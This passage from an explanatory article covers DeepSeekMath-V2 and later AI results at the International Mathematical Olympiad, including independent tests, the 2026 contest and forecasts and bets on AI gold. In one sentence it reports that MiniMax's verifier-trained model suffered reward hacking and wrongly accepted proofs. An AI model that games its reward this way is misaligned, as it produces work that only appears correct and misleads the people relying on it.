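The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) repeated the exercise on the 2026 IMO, whose problems came out after every tested model's training data ended. One model, GLM 5.2, scored 20.7 points in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0, which is in the gold range, in AutoFyn, a different program for running the same model. But the models below the very top failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with either kind of program. Better conditions seem to help a model complete proofs it can nearly reach, but do little when it is missing the central idea.

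The most important unknowns about DeepSeekMath-V2 are how long it ran and on what hardware, which Shao and colleagues do not disclose. On one problem, Nvidia's system found a new proof in its eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes. At that pace, 16 rounds would take about 17 hours, far longer than a 4.5-hour contest session. But it had settled on all four of its full-credit proofs within 76 minutes. Running past the deadline improved one answer, which independent mathematicians then gave 4 points instead of the official 1. A deadline might therefore have made little difference to DeepSeek's results on the problems it solved.

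The 4.5 hours also mean something different for a machine, because many chips can work at once. Nvidia's run used about 4,785 chip-hours over two sessions, an average of more than 500 high-end chips. For the closed results of 2025, Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* noted that the IMO's organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used.

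### Tests by outsiders

MathArena runs models on new contests soon after the problems appear and publishes their responses. *MathArena* (2025) reported that the public models it had tested scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO. DeepSeek's score was 83.3%, but the other models did not use its search procedure, so the difference reflects both the model and the search.

The model's size made independent tests harder to run, even though its weights were open. On 28 November 2025, members of the Lean community (2025) wrote in their online chat that no company was hosting it yet. One member expected little support because the model was expensive to run and few people would use it.

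The most convincing outside evidence is for DeepSeek's method, and it comes from Nvidia, which combined a similar search with its own models and officially entered the 2026 IMO. The system had 4.5 hours per session and no internet access or other tools, and IMO graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off. This can't confirm DeepSeek's own 35 points from the year before, but it shows that a system can reach gold level under a deadline and official grading by repeatedly writing, checking and revising proofs in ordinary language.

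### Open models since the release

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general-purpose model that used some of these techniques, followed within days, in December 2025. It also reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems, so a model did not have to be specialised in proofs to do this.

In March 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that a much smaller open model had reached gold-level performance on the same IMO. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, while DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion. They call their model the second open-weight model to reach this level, after Speciale, but their count leaves out DeepSeekMath-V2.

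Other developers adopted the idea of training against a verifier, a model that reads proofs. *MaxProof*, a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes DeepSeekMath-V2 as one of the first open examples of stable training with such a verifier on difficult mathematics. MiniMax used a verifier as the main source of reward for its M3 model and faced the same problems of wrongly accepted proofs and reward hacking.

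### The 2026 Olympiad

The next IMO took place in Shanghai, with papers on 15 and 16 July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, and that the makers of two Chinese AI systems say their systems did too.

The social media company RedNote entered its model dots-note-3.0. RedNote said AI entrants received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer within a set time without human intervention. It also said it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei reported 42 points for its assistant Celia, but RedNote's score is better supported because The Standard's report names no grader for Huawei's result.

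Official grading also has limits as evidence about AI. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, the writer recalls concerns about what "official IMO certification" would involve and whether it would be transparent. Students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, but a company may be able to withhold a poor result. The published AI scores could then make the field look more reliable than it is.

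Neither perfect score clearly belongs to a model that the public can download. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote had not released the weights at the time of the contest but promised to do so "in the near future". RedNote published dots3-note Preview on 14 August. But according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the contest entry that scored 42 was a separate branch of that model, running inside an internal program that used tools to check and improve its proofs.

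There is less evidence about Huawei's system. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes the assistant, which it calls by its Chinese name, as an agent system built on the open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro. Even if that is right, open weights for the underlying model would not make the whole system open.

Nvidia's score of 30 points is lower, but outsiders can examine it much more easily. NVIDIA (2026) had published the weights of the base model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 4 June, six weeks before the contest. The entry also used two specially trained versions of that model, which the company released after the contest along with the search code and the submitted proofs.

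Unofficial tests suggest that the best general-purpose models had already passed gold level. The investor Deedy Das gave the six problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that each scored 42 points. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest in both programs. Other models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

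The cost had also fallen sharply. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight successor, scored 30 points on the same problems for 12 cents. This was Cline's cheapest gold-level result, but it was only one point above the cut-off, and two AI models graded it. Nvidia's AI graders had overrated the company's official entry by about two points, so human graders might well have given Cline's result a silver.

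## Which bets and forecasts the release bears on

People have been forecasting when an AI would win Olympiad gold since at least 2021, but the rules for judging those forecasts differ. Some questions required an open system, some required a system built before the contest, and some accepted any credible announcement. DeepSeekMath-V2 has open weights, but it came out four months after the contest and DeepSeek gave no running time, so it doesn't meet most of these rules.

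The forecasts below include a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI. Others come from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, and from the prediction markets Manifold (play money) and Polymarket (real money).

| Forecast or challenge | Date | Probability or median | Openness | Timing | Does DeepSeekMath-V2 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
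| IMO Grand Challenge | – | – | Open source | Published before the contest; 4.5 hours a session | No |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on gold | February 2022 | 8% against 16% | Any system | Built before the contest; 4.5 hours a session | No |
| Yudkowsky's own wording | November 2021 | Over 16% | Any system | Capability exists by the end of 2025 | Probably |
| Christiano on the hardest problem | November 2021 | 4% | Any system | As for the bet on gold | No |
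| Forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Any system | Gold by July 2025 | No, already settled |
| $500 bet | 2023 | – | Any system | Most recent IMO | Not needed, already settled |
| Metaculus, open-source gold | October 2025 | 15 August 2026 | Open source | Most recent IMO | Depends on "open source" |
| AIMO grand prize won in 2025 | July 2025 | 17% (Metaculus), 52% (Manifold) | Public sharing | At an approved competition | No |
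| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | Last trades | 0.1% | Left to the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize | By 31 December 2025 | No |

### The Grand Challenge rules

Several of these forecasts borrow from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for testing AI at the Olympiad. Under its draft rules, the AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. It gets no partial credit. It has the same 4.5 hours as the students for each set of three problems and no internet access, but it may use any amount of computing power. The developers must publish the AI as open source before the first day of the contest, and others must be able to reproduce it easily.

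DeepSeekMath-V2 fails the first requirement because it writes its proofs in ordinary prose. It also came out 135 days after the first paper of the 2025 contest, and DeepSeek withheld the training data that others would need to reproduce it. The rule on computing power, however, would have allowed its enormous search, provided the search finished in time.

Under the ban on partial credit, Nvidia's 2026 entry would have scored 28 instead of 30 and missed gold by a point, because two of its points were for partial work.

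### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and in November 2021 they looked for a nearer-term question on which their expectations differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the question they found. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by the same figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

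They staked credibility instead of money. The winner gains the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities the two had given to what happened. The two possible outcomes were worth

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16}\approx 0.13.$$

A gold medal would therefore give Yudkowsky one bit, and no gold by 2025 would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit. For someone who had weighted their opinions equally, one bit would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, while an eighth of a bit would raise Christiano's relative weight by about 10%. The stakes were unequal because both thought gold unlikely, but each expected to gain by his own probability, Christiano 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky 0.05.

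One commenter thought doubling anyone's weight was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

Christiano's other forecast gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases problem 3 would count instead. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the problem that counted was problem 3, which AlphaProof had not solved. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, the tiling problem that OpenAI, DeepMind and DeepSeek all failed to solve. Chen reported the first perfect AI score at an IMO in July 2026, a year after the forecast window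 closed.

In 2022, a commenter who had sat on the jury of another olympiad argued that Christiano's two numbers were too close together. They said that in a year like 2015, a system good at geometry and a few other standard problem types could score 35 points while being far from able to solve a combinatorics problem 6. The 2025 result followed this pattern, but it came from general language models rather than the specialised solvers the commenter had imagined.

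### How the bet was settled

By 2025 the 2022 wording had caused a good deal of confusion. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market about the bet, disagreed over whether a new model could win it by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest could now count. In a longer comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he set out what would make him concede:

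- There must be a credible public announcement that a system built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. By then the software had to be written, the computers in place and the settings chosen.
- Proofs could be formal or in ordinary language. The system could write many candidates but had to choose one itself for grading.
- It had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If nobody would give a running time and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computation, he would assume it had taken longer.
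- He would give developers the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments if the attempt came within a week of the contest, and less after that.

The second condition allows DeepSeekMath-V2's search, since the model picks its own final proof. But DeepSeek trained the model from a base model it released in September 2025, so the system did not exist in July. The presumption about time also applies, because DeepSeek gave no running time for a search that could write thousands of proofs per problem.

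The release would probably count under Yudkowsky's wording, which refers to capability by the end of 2025. Christiano wrote that claiming victory based on a late-2025 attempt would be "not crazy", but that the two of them would then have been predicting different events. He would have put about 10% on a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against Yudkowsky's 16%, a success would then have favored Yudkowsky by $\log_2(0.16/0.10)\approx 0.68$ bits instead of 1.

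Nobody needed that version. Both July announcements came within a week of the contest, and both companies said they had kept to the time limit. According to a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Yudkowsky had expected to work out with Christiano how the debate was settled, and the market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success. Its price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. It then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore had his one bit four months before DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2.

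### Questions that required an open system

The release matters most for the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened in March 2021. In October 2024, the median forecast was July 2026, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2025 to October 2028. A year later, the question had 296 forecasters and an estimate of 15 August 2026. Closed models had reached gold in between, but the forecast for open ones had hardly moved. Forecasters probably expected the next contest, in July 2026, to decide the question.

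Metaculus' criteria accept a gold-level result only on the most recent Olympiad. This rule is meant to stop developers from training on the problems, but they can still do so for up to a year, until the next contest. DeepSeekMath-V2 meets the timing requirement because the 2025 Olympiad was still the most recent in late November, even though that Olympiad's problems had been public for four months.

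Whether DeepSeekMath-V2 counts as open depends on the definition. If freely licensed weights are enough, its release answered the question about eight and a half months before the median forecast date. It doesn't qualify under the Grand Challenge's definition, which also requires publication before the contest and easy reproduction. Nvidia's 2026 entry doesn't qualify either, because the company released two of its trained models only after the contest.

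Two smaller questions were about public access to a model instead of its source code. In December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, the month DeepSeek released its model. The match was partly luck, since there were only 15 forecasters and the middle range of their forecasts spanned more than a year. The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no on 29 July. Eight days earlier Huang and Yang had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the contest, had solved five problems, though they used their own checking procedure.

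The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize in November 2023 to encourage openly shared models. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, $5 million of its $10 million goes to the first model that enters an approved competition and performs at IMO gold standard. An expert panel grades readable solutions, and entrants must follow a protocol for sharing their work publicly. A lab cannot win by publishing a score on past problems, so DeepSeek's result did not qualify.

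Forecasts for this prize differed widely. In July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance of a win in 2025. Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* put the chance of a win before 2026 at 52%, though only 21 people had traded. The lower forecast was better. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event notice from NII, a Japanese research institute, reports that a little over $2.5 million in prizes was awarded in 2026 among more than 4,000 teams, which is too little to include the grand prize.

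The organisers have since adopted a stricter standard of openness than DeepSeek's. In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. Entrants cannot build on DeepSeekMath-V2, because the contest is open only to models built on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data as well as the weights.

Polymarket's market on whether an AI would win IMO gold in 2025 resolved "No" because its rules relied on the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and neither recognised a winner. Anyone who bought "Yes" because of the July headlines and held on lost, while on Manifold "Yes" won. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on Polymarket, and the last trades priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. The market for the following year kept the same two sources,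 yet "Yes" traded at about 82 cents in June 2026, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Only $6,000 had been traded, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people expected.

### What July had settled and what November added

The other forecasts had no openness condition, so the closed models settled them in July. The largest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in the fields concerned and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the July 2025 outcome a 2.3% probability and the experts gave it 8.6%, which is close to Christiano's figure. Under the scoring rule of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, the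 experts would beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits.

However, that is one question out of 38. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The Olympiad miss is good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it doesn't help much in deciding whose views on AI risk to trust.

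In 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, $500 that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. They used the Metaculus question's conditions but dropped the open-source requirement, and the writer said a closed system would be preferable. The July results met those terms.

What November added was an open system at the same score. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and DeepSeek released its weights on 27 November, 131 days later. The Independent's *China’s DeepSeek releases first AI capable of top score at maths Olympiad* described DeepSeekMath-V2 as the first open model capable of gold. (The headline is wrong on two counts: closed models had got there first, and 35 points is not the top score.)

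The interval of about 4.3 months is close to the lag of roughly four months between open-weight and closed models that Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026, cited in First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. First Proof's own results suggest a much wider gap on harder work. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, allowed 24 hours, and had 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. ProofCouncil, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra itself solved seven. The only open-weight entrant, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, made major errors in every submission.

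The reviewers found the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. By that comparison, open models were at least ten months behind when the test took place. The comparison rests on one open-weight system, which might have done better with a better search program. But Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, had reportedly scored full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems that summer, so open models can nearly match closed ones on Olympiad problems and still be far behind in research.

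Even the 131 days may flatter the open model. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 problems explains why.

### What Olympiad gold predicts

Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that the headline results might not be the most informative ones, and that creative solutions to hard problems would reveal more than the colour of the medal. Afterwards, Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 problems happened to be a poor test of this, because five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

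In a contest like that, every system that can solve all the problems except the hardest scores 35, however much the systems differ in ability. The matching scores of OpenAI, DeepMind and DeepSeek therefore don't show that their systems were equally good, and DeepSeek may have been further behind than the dates suggest.

Epoch AI's argument is about how much people learned in July 2025, given what models could already do that spring. For someone whose expectations dated from 2022, gold was still a large surprise. Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, so he would be treating the medal as about twice as likely in the faster or more abrupt world as in the alternative.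 He also said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Much of the dispute is about how far Olympiad problems are from research. In the 2023 discussion of the $500 bet, one commenter guessed that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems. They expected that going from gold to transformative research would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, given suitable training data and feedback. Others in that discussion expected AI to get good at mathematics without becoming as capable in general, as had happened with chess and Go, because computers can check proofs and models can train on the results.

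Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued for caution in July 2025. Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as likely obstacles, but said some or all of them might soon be overcome. He answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon.

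The obstacles soon disappeared. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of new results that an internal model had produced on open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

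Litt was describing the evidence available in July 2025, and five Olympiad proofs did not make a proof of the Riemann hypothesis foreseeable. Claude also had human help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, the proof came only sixteen months after Litt's remark, much sooner than one might have expected from the difference between problems that take people hours and problems that take them years.
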